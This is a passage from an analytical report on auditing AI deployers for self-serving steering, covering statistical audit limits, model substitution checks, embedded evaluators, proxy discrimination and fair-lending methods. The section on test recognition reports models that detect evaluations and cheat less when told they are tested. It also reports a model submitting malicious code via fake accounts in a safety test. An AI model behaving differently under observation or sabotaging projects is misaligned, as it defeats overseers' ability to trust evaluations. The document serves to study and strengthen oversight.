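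Researchers who use planted flaws mostly accept these limits. Treutlein and colleagues present their game as a test of basic cases. Passing such a test is a minimum requirement for trusting an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which way of planting a behavior produces models most like future ones, and recommend testing tools on models made in many ways. Szablewski and colleagues suggest adding models that inherited their quirks, since these are hard to audit and take few resources to make.

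Planted flaws may also be harder to find than natural ones when researchers train the model to hide them. Marks and colleagues did this, and they acknowledge that it may be unrealistic. A firm whose chatbot picked up a bias by accident would have had no reason to train it to hide that bias.

Anthropic reports that its agent that holds probing conversations with models brought out behaviors in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, such as a tendency to drift into a state of "spiritual bliss". The method therefore isn't limited to planted flaws, but nobody knows how many natural behaviors it missed.

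A bias that outsiders have already measured would make a better test. Finke and Casper found that xAI's models are more lenient toward xAI than other companies' models are. xAI could give its models' weights and training data to auditors who hadn't heard of the result and see whether they found the bias and its cause. Repeating this with several known biases would give a first estimate of how often such audits miss natural biases, at least those large enough for outsiders to detect.

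## The view that assurance depends on who audits and what the deployer stands to gain

If xAI invited auditors to check its models for leniency toward xAI, it would choose the auditors, decide what to show them and settle in advance what they could publish. Most deployers are in the same position. They hold nearly all the evidence about their own models, and they gain from a clean result. On this view, the number of tests matters less than who runs them, how much they can see, and whether the deployer could profit from steering.

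Suppose two banks use the same chatbot to advise customers on funds, and both pass the same tests. If one earns the same fee on every fund and the other earns commission on only some, only the second has a reason to make the chatbot favor some funds over others. An auditor should ask that bank for more evidence.

### Why more tests of the same kind add little

Repeating a test protects an auditor against bad luck, but not against a blind spot that every repetition shares, such as a cleaned-up version of the model that the deployer keeps for auditors. Let b be the probability that a blind spot hides the steering completely. If none does, let d be the chance that a single test catches the steering. The probability that n tests all miss it is then

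b + (1 − b) · (1 − d)ⁿ

As the tests accumulate, the chance that a steering model passes them all falls toward the chance that its steering lies in the auditor's blind spot, but never below it. Suppose one model in ten steers, the chance of a blind spot is 30 percent, each test has a 50 percent chance of catching steering outside it, and no test ever flags an honest model. One clean test lowers the chance of steering from 10 percent to 6.7 percent, and ten lower it to 3.2 percent. Another thousand leave it at 3.2 percent. If the auditor instead halves the blind spot, perhaps by gaining access to the live system, ten clean tests lower the chance of steering to 1.6 percent.

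A deployer can also commission several audits and publish only the one it likes. If each of five auditors has a 60 percent chance of catching the steering, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of them misses it. Customers could then learn almost nothing from the published audit, even if the auditor was honest. They would need to know how many audits the deployer ordered, which the deployer could prove by announcing each audit before it starts.

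### Whether customers get the model that auditors tested

A deployer may change its model after an audit without meaning to deceive anyone. It might switch to a smaller version to save money, or its vendor might release an update. Engineers call this model substitution. The audit's findings may not apply to the new model.

An auditor can check whether the deployer has substituted another model by sending the same questions to the live service and to a copy of the audited model, then comparing the answers. Suppose the copy recommends the bank's own savings account in 30 of 100 answers and the live service does so in 45 of 100. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor randomly splits the 200 answers into two groups of 100, thousands of times. About 4 percent of the splits produce a gap at least that large. This is weak evidence, but the auditor can combine results from hundreds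 of questions. If the service also provides each word's probability, the auditor usually needs far fewer questions.

If the deployer cooperates, the auditor can check the weights directly by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file of weights. Some hardware can also certify which file a server has loaded. But a matching hash covers only the weights, so the deployer can still change the instructions it gives the model or the product data the model looks up. In the case of the stale fund price, the fault was in the product data.

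Comparing answers also covers those changes, at least for the questions the auditor asks. If the answers don't match, the auditor needs to repeat the audit, but the mismatch doesn't establish steering, because the new model may be just as fair as the old one.

### Models that recognise a test

Even an unchanged model may behave differently with auditors than with customers if it can tell them apart. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

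In one of the tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, reported the figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found the same tendency in its own newer models.

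A model can suspect a test and carry on as before, so the 96 percent figure doesn't measure how much behavior changes. Anthropic's own audits come a little closer. They use readings of a model's internal activity to score each conversation from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested, and a score of 6 or more means that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the share of conversations that scored 6 or more:

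| Model | Share of audit conversations |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema's complaint is that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how far, or in which direction, the awareness changed what Mythos 5.2 did.

A small experiment on a related model suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the instructions opened by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, it cheated in 7 percent. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days, reports the comparison for a single task and calls the findings tentative. If they hold up, an auditor whose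 test was as easy to recognize would have missed about four-fifths of the cheating.

This also makes improvement hard to interpret. In a July 2026 AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, and newer Claude models later behaved better in the same scenario. Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the difference, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

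Models' ability to recognize tests is probably a smaller problem in audits for steering than in alignment evaluations. Alignment evaluations often place a model in an elaborate fictional scenario, and unrealistic details can give the test away. But a question about pensions typed into a bank's app looks the same whether a customer or an auditor typed it. Here an outsider posing as a customer has an advantage over a laboratory with full access. An auditor with more control can also repeat peralice's comparison by asking the same questions with and without a line announcing a test, and report the difference along with the main result.

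### Levels of assurance

Financial auditors tell readers how much work supports a conclusion. In a full audit, they give reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level, and state an opinion that the accounts are fair. In a review, which consists mainly of asking questions and comparing figures, they give limited assurance and state only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong.

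A deployer that says it looked for a self-serving factor and found none is offering something like limited assurance. An auditor would have to give reasonable assurance to support the claim that steering stays below a stated size and frequency, because the evidence must be strong enough to justify those limits.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and 47 co-authors, 2026) proposes a similar scale, with four AI Assurance Levels, for companies that develop the most advanced models. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a system that involves some outside testing with limited access, and Fortune (2026) compares it to the evaluations that AI labs already allow. AAL-4 is continuous verification designed to withstand deception. According to The Decoder, it is meant to be "treaty-grade", so that governments could base international agreements on it. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for advanced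 AI in general.

They also want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions. An audit for steering needs the same breadth, because if a deployer picks the model that serves its own interests from several equally accurate ones, the only evidence is in its records of the models it rejected.

The comparison with finance is limited because financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules that define a correct figure, and AI auditors have nothing equivalent. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and that companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Steering is easier to define than loss of control, but an auditor still needs to know what a disinterested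 model would have recommended. An assurance level will mostly describe how hard the auditor looked until researchers know how often that kind of audit misses a natural bias.

### Auditors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 two leading AI companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that took part, had called for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argued that this is too late to catch problems that arise during development or in the company's own use of the model, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

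| Evaluator | Company | Arrangement | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Risk levels, incidents and safeguards |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control measures |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behavior |

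METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has the widest access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions with reasons. Akinai's Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that METR's team sees roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except for a few categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models.

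Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing. It can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it makes the final decision on what falls into them, but METR may state publicly what access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower access and weaker rights. Those in the lowest of its three tiers see only what Anthropic chooses to show them and need its approval to publish.

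These terms suit an assessment of catastrophic risk better than an audit for steering. An auditor looking for steering would need the customer data, because it shows who received which recommendation and what they lost by following it.

OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describes the conditions its staff will work under.

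OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but praises the choice of assessors.

An assessment that METR published on November 5 shows how redaction can make an audit harder to check. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the missing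 material, Anthropic refused to supply it. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish business, wrote to the committee that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

Inside access still revealed information that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. A deployer could describe a small amount of steering in a similarly incomplete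 way.

### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In the long run, it would like a pooled fund or a government to pay for evaluations. Neither source of funding exists yet, so Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations. It is also discussing trials in which nonprofits such as METR would use their own funds. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it still has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

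Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that social ties are a problem as well as money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR staff would probably have to step aside if the rules for accountants applied to them. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

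Anthropic's power to revoke an evaluator's invitation is a separate problem from the social ties, and it is harder to fix. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and neither can a lender facing a fair-lending review. An evaluator who wants to stay invited has a reason to soften a finding, even if nobody asks them to.

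Independence also doesn't make an auditor competent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). That position suits its members, but it is partly right, because a small outside team can't know a company's systems as well as the people who built them.

### A conclusion accepted on different grounds

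A critical auditor can add something even without overturning the result, as METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 15, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior by its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the conclusion but not with much of the argument. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

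METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. It considered a benchmark that Anthropic relied on a poor substitute for testing the monitoring system directly. METR also counted a real incident as an example of serious, undiscovered misbehavior confined to particular contexts, which Anthropic had argued was unlikely. The private version of the report described past cases of worrying behavior and how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR judged the monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested and recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

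METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal report, because METR wrote it under older terms than those announced in October. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. This is to Anthropic's credit, although readers can't tell how often a company with a veto would do the same.

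In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. When METR reviewed the matching section of the August 2026 edition, it agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

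How long an assurance lasts depends on its grounds. If a model is judged safe because it lacks some ability, that judgment may not hold for the next model. If an auditor vouches for the bank chatbot's pension advice because the bank sells no pensions, the assurance holds only until the bank starts selling them.

### Removing the reward for steering

Some remedies change the deployer's incentives instead of testing its model. In the scoring formula U + λ · F, the deployer's interest affects the ranking only if F differs between options. If the bank earns the same on every fund, λ · F adds the same amount to every score, and the customer gets the best fund no matter how large λ is. The SEC's withdrawn proposal would also have let firms "eliminate" a conflict by ending the business arrangement behind it.

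If a bank earns the same fee on every fund, the fee gives it no reason to favor one fund over another. But the bank still has a conflict of interest when a customer asks whether to invest or pay off a mortgage, because it earns a fee only if the customer invests. Few businesses could make every possible answer equally profitable.

A deployer can also keep revenue data, and the staff responsible for revenue, away from the people who build the model. An engineer who can't see what each product earns can't easily add earnings to the objective, or choose the most profitable of twenty candidate models. An auditor can check this separation using ordinary records, such as data access logs, release approvals and bonus formulas, which is much easier than interpreting a language model's weights.

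A team that can't see the company's revenue figures can't correct a model's bias toward raising revenue. Lenders already face this problem when they hide data on race from their modellers. Someone outside the team, such as a compliance unit or an embedded auditor, would need access to both the model and the revenue figures. The executives who set the team's goals will also know what the company earns, even if the team doesn't.

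The main objection is that neither remedy addresses what a model learns from public data, such as a preference for a bank that happens to get favourable coverage online. If the partiality Finke and Casper measured came from such data, separating teams would not have prevented it.

A bank that earns the same fee on every fund gains nothing when its chatbot favours the bank's own brand, so it has little reason to leave that preference in place once someone finds it. The bank would still need outcome tests to discover the preference, but it would have no financial reason to choose an auditor who was likely to miss it.

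## Whether removing an input removes the factor

A model may favour a firm's profitable products even if the firm keeps its revenue figures from the model's builders, because other inputs can carry the same information. The firm's claim that the model receives no revenue figures would be true, but it would not rule out this bias.

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a decision tree trained to predict who has a high income, as a bank might when deciding on loans. The training data was a standard dataset of about 48,000 people, with gender removed. The tree sorted people through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the first was about relationship status. Two of the possible values were "husband" and "wife", so the question was largely about gender. Nobody intended this, so a bank's use of such a tree might be lawful under the intent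 standard that federal credit regulators adopted in 2026.

An auditor could catch that proxy by reading the list of inputs, but other proxies appear only when inputs are combined. Suppose a firm earns a high margin on its own funds in share class A and on rivals' funds in class B, and almost nothing on the other two combinations. If all four are equally common, neither the issuer nor the share class alone helps predict the margin, but together they determine it exactly. Someone who reviews variables one at a time, as lenders often do, would approve both.

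This also weakens the A/B tests that the SEC suggested. If a firm retrains its model without the margin and the recommendations hardly change, the margin may never have mattered, or the remaining inputs may serve as proxies for it.

Whether the remaining inputs stand in for a removed profit margin depends largely on what the model learns to predict. If the target is past sales, and the firm's staff pushed profitable funds, a model that reconstructs the margin from other inputs will predict those sales better. Reconstructing the margin helps much less when the target is clients' actual returns.

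### Association and influence

Datta and colleagues define a proxy as a step in a model's computation whose result is associated with the forbidden attribute and influences the model's output.

They measure association between the result X and the attribute Z as

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the total uncertainty about the pair. The measure is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each perfectly predicts the other. Influence is the probability that the output changes when the auditor replaces one person's result at that step with a randomly chosen person's. The auditor sets a threshold for each measure, and a step that reaches both is a proxy.

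Testing only whether inputs are associated with a trait such as race would flag harmless models. Suppose a bank serves four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black, and lends in only one of each. Zip code predicts race, but whether the bank lends in a zip code doesn't. With enough inputs, an auditor can predict almost any trait, so a ban on inputs that jointly predict race would rule out most learned models. Testing only whether inputs influence the model's output would also flag harmless models, because every useful input does.

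Checking whether the final decisions are associated with race isn't enough either. In another of the paper's examples, a bank uses zip code to direct loan offers to white people, and masks this by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan. For instance, if half of each group wants a loan, the bank could make offers to the interested white people and the uninterested Black people, so that half of each group gets an offer. A chatbot could similarly recommend the firm's funds to customers who are ready to buy and rivals' funds to those only browsing.

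An auditor who counted accepted loans or completed purchases would probably notice both schemes, so the masked proxy is partly a reason to measure outcomes better. But Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition of proxy use can satisfy four reasonable requirements at once if it considers only how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, because a proxy's effect can cancel out before it reaches the output. Their own definition therefore depends on how the program is written, so an auditor who uses it needs to see the program. A dishonest deployer could also rewrite the program to hide the proxy.

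Even after a proxy is found, Datta and colleagues leave it to human judgment whether the model should use it. They trained a model on Japanese credit records without gender, and it relied on joblessness, which was somewhat associated with gender but is also something a lender has good reason to consider.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes a narrower definition by the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, under which a variable is a proxy only if its predictive power comes from its link with the protected trait. Suppose a firm's newest funds have the highest margins, but its recommender considers a fund's age only because a long record makes returns easier to predict. Prince and Schwarcz would not call age a proxy for the margin, but the two-part test might flag it for review. The two-part test seems the better place to start because an auditor rarely knows in advance why a variable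 is useful.

### Searching a model for proxies

In a linear model, an auditor can search for combinations of inputs systematically. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, start from a model that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

A component of the model is any sum that takes between none and all of each term:

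P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

Components must be able to include fractions of terms because all of one term plus 70 percent of another may correlate more strongly with race than any sum of whole terms. A component's association is the square of its correlation with the protected trait, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output.

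The auditor can't test the components one by one because there are infinitely many. The method instead finds the most influential component among those whose association reaches the chosen threshold. If that component's influence falls below the influence threshold, the model has no proxy.

The exact search is hard to solve, and the software sometimes stopped early. A faster version overestimates influence, generally by a factor of three to four in one test, so it can raise false alarms but can't miss a proxy. If it finds no proxy, that proves the model has none above the thresholds, which is a much stronger conclusion than most audits can support. The proof covers only the trait the auditor named and the population in the data.

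Yeom and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities, after removing every input that measured race directly, which left 90 inputs. The protected trait was the gap between a community's Black and white population shares. The strongest association between any single input and this gap was 0.73, while a component made from 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Removing the single input most closely associated with the gap would have achieved little, because closely related inputs produced proxies nearly as strong.

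An auditor can also exempt one input whose use is justified. Yeom and colleagues did this with gang membership in their approximation of a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. The proxies for race in that model were already weak, and every one that remained after the exemption had an association below 0.033. For a fund recommender, the obvious input to exempt is the cost to the client. Cost may be associated with the firm's margin, but a good adviser has to consider it. The exemption no longer applies if other inputs combine with cost to track the margin clearly better than cost does alone.

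Nonlinear models are harder to search. In the earlier example, the issuer and share class jointly determine the margin, but no weighted sum of the two correlates with it, so the linear method would find nothing. For decision trees, Datta and colleagues check every expression in the program, and the number of possibilities can grow exponentially. Their method can also miss a proxy made of many separate expressions that each have little influence.

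Researchers expected deep neural networks to need new techniques. Sparse autoencoders now identify features in language models that may be steps in their computation. But if a feature is active whenever the firm's funds come up, that shows only an association. To show that the feature influences the advice, the auditor has to suppress it and see whether the advice changes. Finding no such feature falls far short of the proof available for a linear model.

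### A fund recommender without the margin

Suppose a firm's recommender scores funds for each client. The firm earns a margin on each fund, which is a percentage of the client's investment each year. It has removed this margin from the recommender's inputs, but the recommender still uses each fund's issuer, share class and age.

The auditor first tests whether these inputs can reconstruct the margin. Using the firm's accounts for 200 funds, the auditor fits this rule:

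- Start with 0.10.
- Add 0.40 if the firm issued the fund.
- Add 0.20 if the share class pays commission.
- Add 0.10 if the fund is less than three years old.

On another 100 funds, the rule explains 90 percent of the variation in margins, so the remaining inputs still contain most of the information in the column the firm deleted. If the rule had failed, the auditor would still have needed to try more flexible rules, because the margin might be predictable only from a combination of inputs.

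The auditor next tests whether the reconstructed margin affects the ranking when value to the client stays the same. These four funds are worth the same to a particular client, after fees and allowing for risk:

| Fund | Issuer | Pays commission | Age | Reconstructed margin | Value to client | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The firm | Yes | 1 year | 0.80 | 5.00 | 5.24 |
| B | The firm | No | 9 years | 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.15 |
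| C | A rival | Yes | 9 years | 0.30 | 5.00 | 5.09 |
| D | A rival | No | 9 years | 0.10 | 5.00 | 5.03 |

A disinterested recommender would score these funds equally. Here each score equals the value plus 0.3 times the reconstructed margin, which is the formula U + λ · F with λ = 0.3, even though F is not an input. A rival's fund with a value of 5.10 and a reconstructed margin of 0.10 would score 5.13 and lose to fund A, even though fund A is worth less to the client.

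To find out how often this matters, the auditor can subtract the margin's contribution from every score and count the clients whose top fund changes. If 12 clients in 100 get a different recommendation, the proxy has real influence. If no recommendations change, the proxy is harmless for the clients and funds tested.

A matched-pair test that changed only the firm's earnings would wrongly clear this recommender. The margin isn't one of the recommender's inputs, so its scores would stay the same if the firm's earnings on fund A doubled. The auditor has to vary the inputs that stand in for the margin.

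A recommender that scores funds only by their value to the client could also produce the scores in the table. Suppose the funds come with telephone support from their issuers, which the auditor's measure of value leaves out. If the support is worth 0.24 to the client for fund A, 0.15 for B, 0.09 for C and 0.03 for D, this recommender's scores will match the table exactly. Studies of Amazon's rankings face the same problem.

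A second firm that sells the same funds on different terms could help to separate favouritism from quality, because the telephone support is the same whoever sells the fund. If the second firm's recommender also ranks fund A first, even though that firm earns little on it, quality is the more likely explanation. Quality is a poor explanation if each firm's recommender ranks highest the funds that earn that firm the most.

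If the auditor concludes that the recommender is steering clients, the firm could delete the issuer, share class and age as well. But share class affects what clients pay, so a recommender without it may choose needlessly expensive versions of a fund.

Leaving the margin in during training may work better. Suppose the recommender is a linear model trained on past sales in which staff pushed profitable funds. If the margin is an input, its weight can capture the effect of the push, leaving the other weights to reflect what clients value. The firm then enters the same margin for every fund when the model makes recommendations, so the margin can't affect the ranking. If the firm deletes the margin before training, the weights on issuer, share class and age capture the effect of the push instead.

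The SEC asked commenters whether firms ever give a model information about their own interests so they can instruct it to ignore those interests. A flat ban on such inputs would rule out this remedy. But the remedy fails if the other inputs predict the firm's margin so well that training can't separate their effects from the margin's.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

The auditor in this example had the firm's true margins. Fair-lending auditors often lack the equivalent and have to estimate applicants' race with BISG, the surname-and-address method. It gives the probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r as

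P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′)

where P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in that area, and the sum runs over all groups.

Suppose 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are white, and that 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The formula gives a weight of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to the applicant being Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 to the applicant being white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or two in three.

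The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false wherever relatives live near one another. It also relies on census data, which often undercount minority groups and whose surname files omit many of their less common names (*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, 2024). *STRATA* (2025) reports an overall error rate of 15.1 percent on Florida voter records and notes that BISG often labels members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white.

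Errors like these tend to be related to the outcome the auditor is studying, so they can badly mislead an audit that could have tolerated random errors. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a high-income neighbourhood has 70 residents from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a low-income neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second. The true approval rates are 70 percent for the advantaged group and 30 percent for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who infers group from neighbourhood assigns everyone in the first to the advantaged group and everyone in the second to the disadvantaged group, and so measures a gap of 100 points.

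The errors can also shrink a gap. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their own race, with average car insurance premiums for people of their zip code, age and gender. A version of BISG that also uses first names labelled about a third of the Black voters white. These are the gaps between Black and white voters' average monthly premiums:

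| How the gap was calculated | Gap |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | $2.66 |
| Estimated race, counting only the mixing of groups | $1.71 |
| Estimated race, as an auditor would measure it | $3.42 |

Mislabelling shrinks the measured gap because many voters labelled Black are white, and white voters' premiums are lower on average. But the method also tends to assign people to the largest group in their neighbourhood, and premiums vary by neighbourhood. For Black voters this second effect was stronger, so the measured gap grew, while for Asian voters it fell from $2.04 to $1.77. An auditor who has only estimates of race can't tell whether the measured gap is too large or too small.

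According to *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), standard BISG estimates of a disparity are biased unless the outcome is independent of race once surname, address and the other recorded variables are known. An auditor looking for discrimination can't assume this, because it would mean that race makes no further difference to the outcome among otherwise similar neighbours who share a surname.

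Chen and colleagues note that BISG supported a $98 million fine against a major car lender, and that critics objected partly because the method appeared to overstate disparities. Chen and colleagues suggest using its probabilities directly instead of assigning each person to one group, although that tends to understate disparities. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) adds voter-file data on where each surname is common. Xin and colleagues point to a different solution, in which a trusted third party holds people's real demographic data and runs the analysis without showing the data to the company.

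### Protected traits and firm interests

Lenders know which traits to check for. Chen and colleagues list twelve across the two main federal fair-lending laws, including race, sex and receipt of public assistance. A deployer that audits its own model has better data than a lender, but no law lists the interests it should check for.

Outside auditors may have neither the firm's margins nor a list of the products that earn it money. If they guess, they can be misled, much as lenders are when they use BISG to estimate applicants' race from surnames and addresses. Suppose a recommender adds 0.15 to the score of every fund that earns the firm money. An outsider compares the firm's own funds with rivals' funds, unaware that half of the rivals' funds secretly pay the firm a share of their revenue. The rivals' funds then get an average boost of 0.075, so the outsider measures only half of the true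 favouritism. The firm could fix this by giving an auditor its margins in confidence. That is easier than collecting applicants' race, because the margins are already in the firm's accounts.

A firm may have interests that its accounts don't cover, such as retaining customers, protecting its reputation or pleasing a government whose contracts it hopes to win. An auditor needs a measure of each interest before testing for association or influence. Retention is fairly easy to measure, since a firm can see who comes back. Reputation is harder, though researchers have approached it by scoring how leniently chatbots discuss their makers' scandals. A political aim may be known only to a few executives. A proof that a linear model contains no proxy for the margin would not rule out a proxy for any of these other interests.

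Interests also change more easily than protected traits. A new commission agreement can immediately turn a neutral input into a proxy for an interest, without any change to the model.

It is also harder to decide which proxies are acceptable. A lender has no legitimate reason to prefer one race, but a firm's interests often overlap with its customers'. People tend to stay with an adviser who serves them well, so a feature that predicts retention may also predict good advice. An auditor would have to find cases where the firm's interests conflict with the customer's, such as when a customer would be better off closing the account.

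## When a search for a less harmful model may stop

When an auditor finds that a recommender steers clients, the firm may reply that no better model was available. Lenders give the same answer about gaps in their approval rates. A critic can refute that answer by producing a less discriminatory alternative (LDA). But if a lender has searched for an LDA without finding one, it will want to know when it may stop, and its regulator what the failed search proves.

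### Searching every linear model

For simple models, a computer can sometimes settle the matter. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, search the class of linear classifiers, which approve a loan if the weighted sum of the applicant's details is high enough. The program looks for the weights that

minimise the gap between groups, subject to FNR ≤ FNR₀ and FPR ≤ FPR₀

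FNR is the model's rejection rate among applicants who would repay, and FPR is its approval rate among applicants who would default. The subscript 0 marks the lender's existing model. Limiting both errors separately protects the lender's profits, because a model could otherwise keep the same overall accuracy while approving more people who default.

The program records whether the model makes a mistake on each applicant. It then uses branch and bound, which divides the possible models into groups and discards any group that can't contain a better model than the best one so far. It tracks the smallest gap found so far and a lower limit that no linear model can beat on those data, and the search is complete when the two are equal. If no weights satisfy the limits on errors, or the smallest possible gap is barely below the existing one, the lender has proof that no useful linear alternative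 exists.

Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, one for each combination of three public datasets, two types of existing model and three sets of lending conditions. They measured the gap between two groups' false negative rates. In every audit, they found a model with a smaller gap than the existing one on the audit data, and in 14 they could certify that no linear model did better. When they tried the new models on other applicants, the gap was still smaller in 15 of the 18 audits.

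A new model that does well on the audit data can do worse on other applicants. In one audit, based on 1,000 German loan records, the new model eliminated a gap of 12.3 percentage points on the audit data without increasing either type of error. On fresh records it narrowed the gap only from 6.9 to 4.7 points, and it approved 62 percent of the people who would default, compared with 34 percent for the original, an increase few lenders would accept. The program had chosen weights for 56 inputs using data from only about 200 people, and weights chosen that way can fit those people but few others.

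A certificate that no alternative exists likewise covers only one class of models and one dataset. Gillis and colleagues point out that a non-linear model, extra inputs or a different outcome to predict might still produce an alternative. The certificate can even depend on a single applicant. On the German data, no linear model matched a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on both error rates. When the researchers relaxed the limits slightly, they found a linear model with no gap. It approved 49.2 percent of the people who would default, compared with the forest's 47.5 percent, a difference of one applicant in a sample that small.

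### Models that look perfect in hindsight

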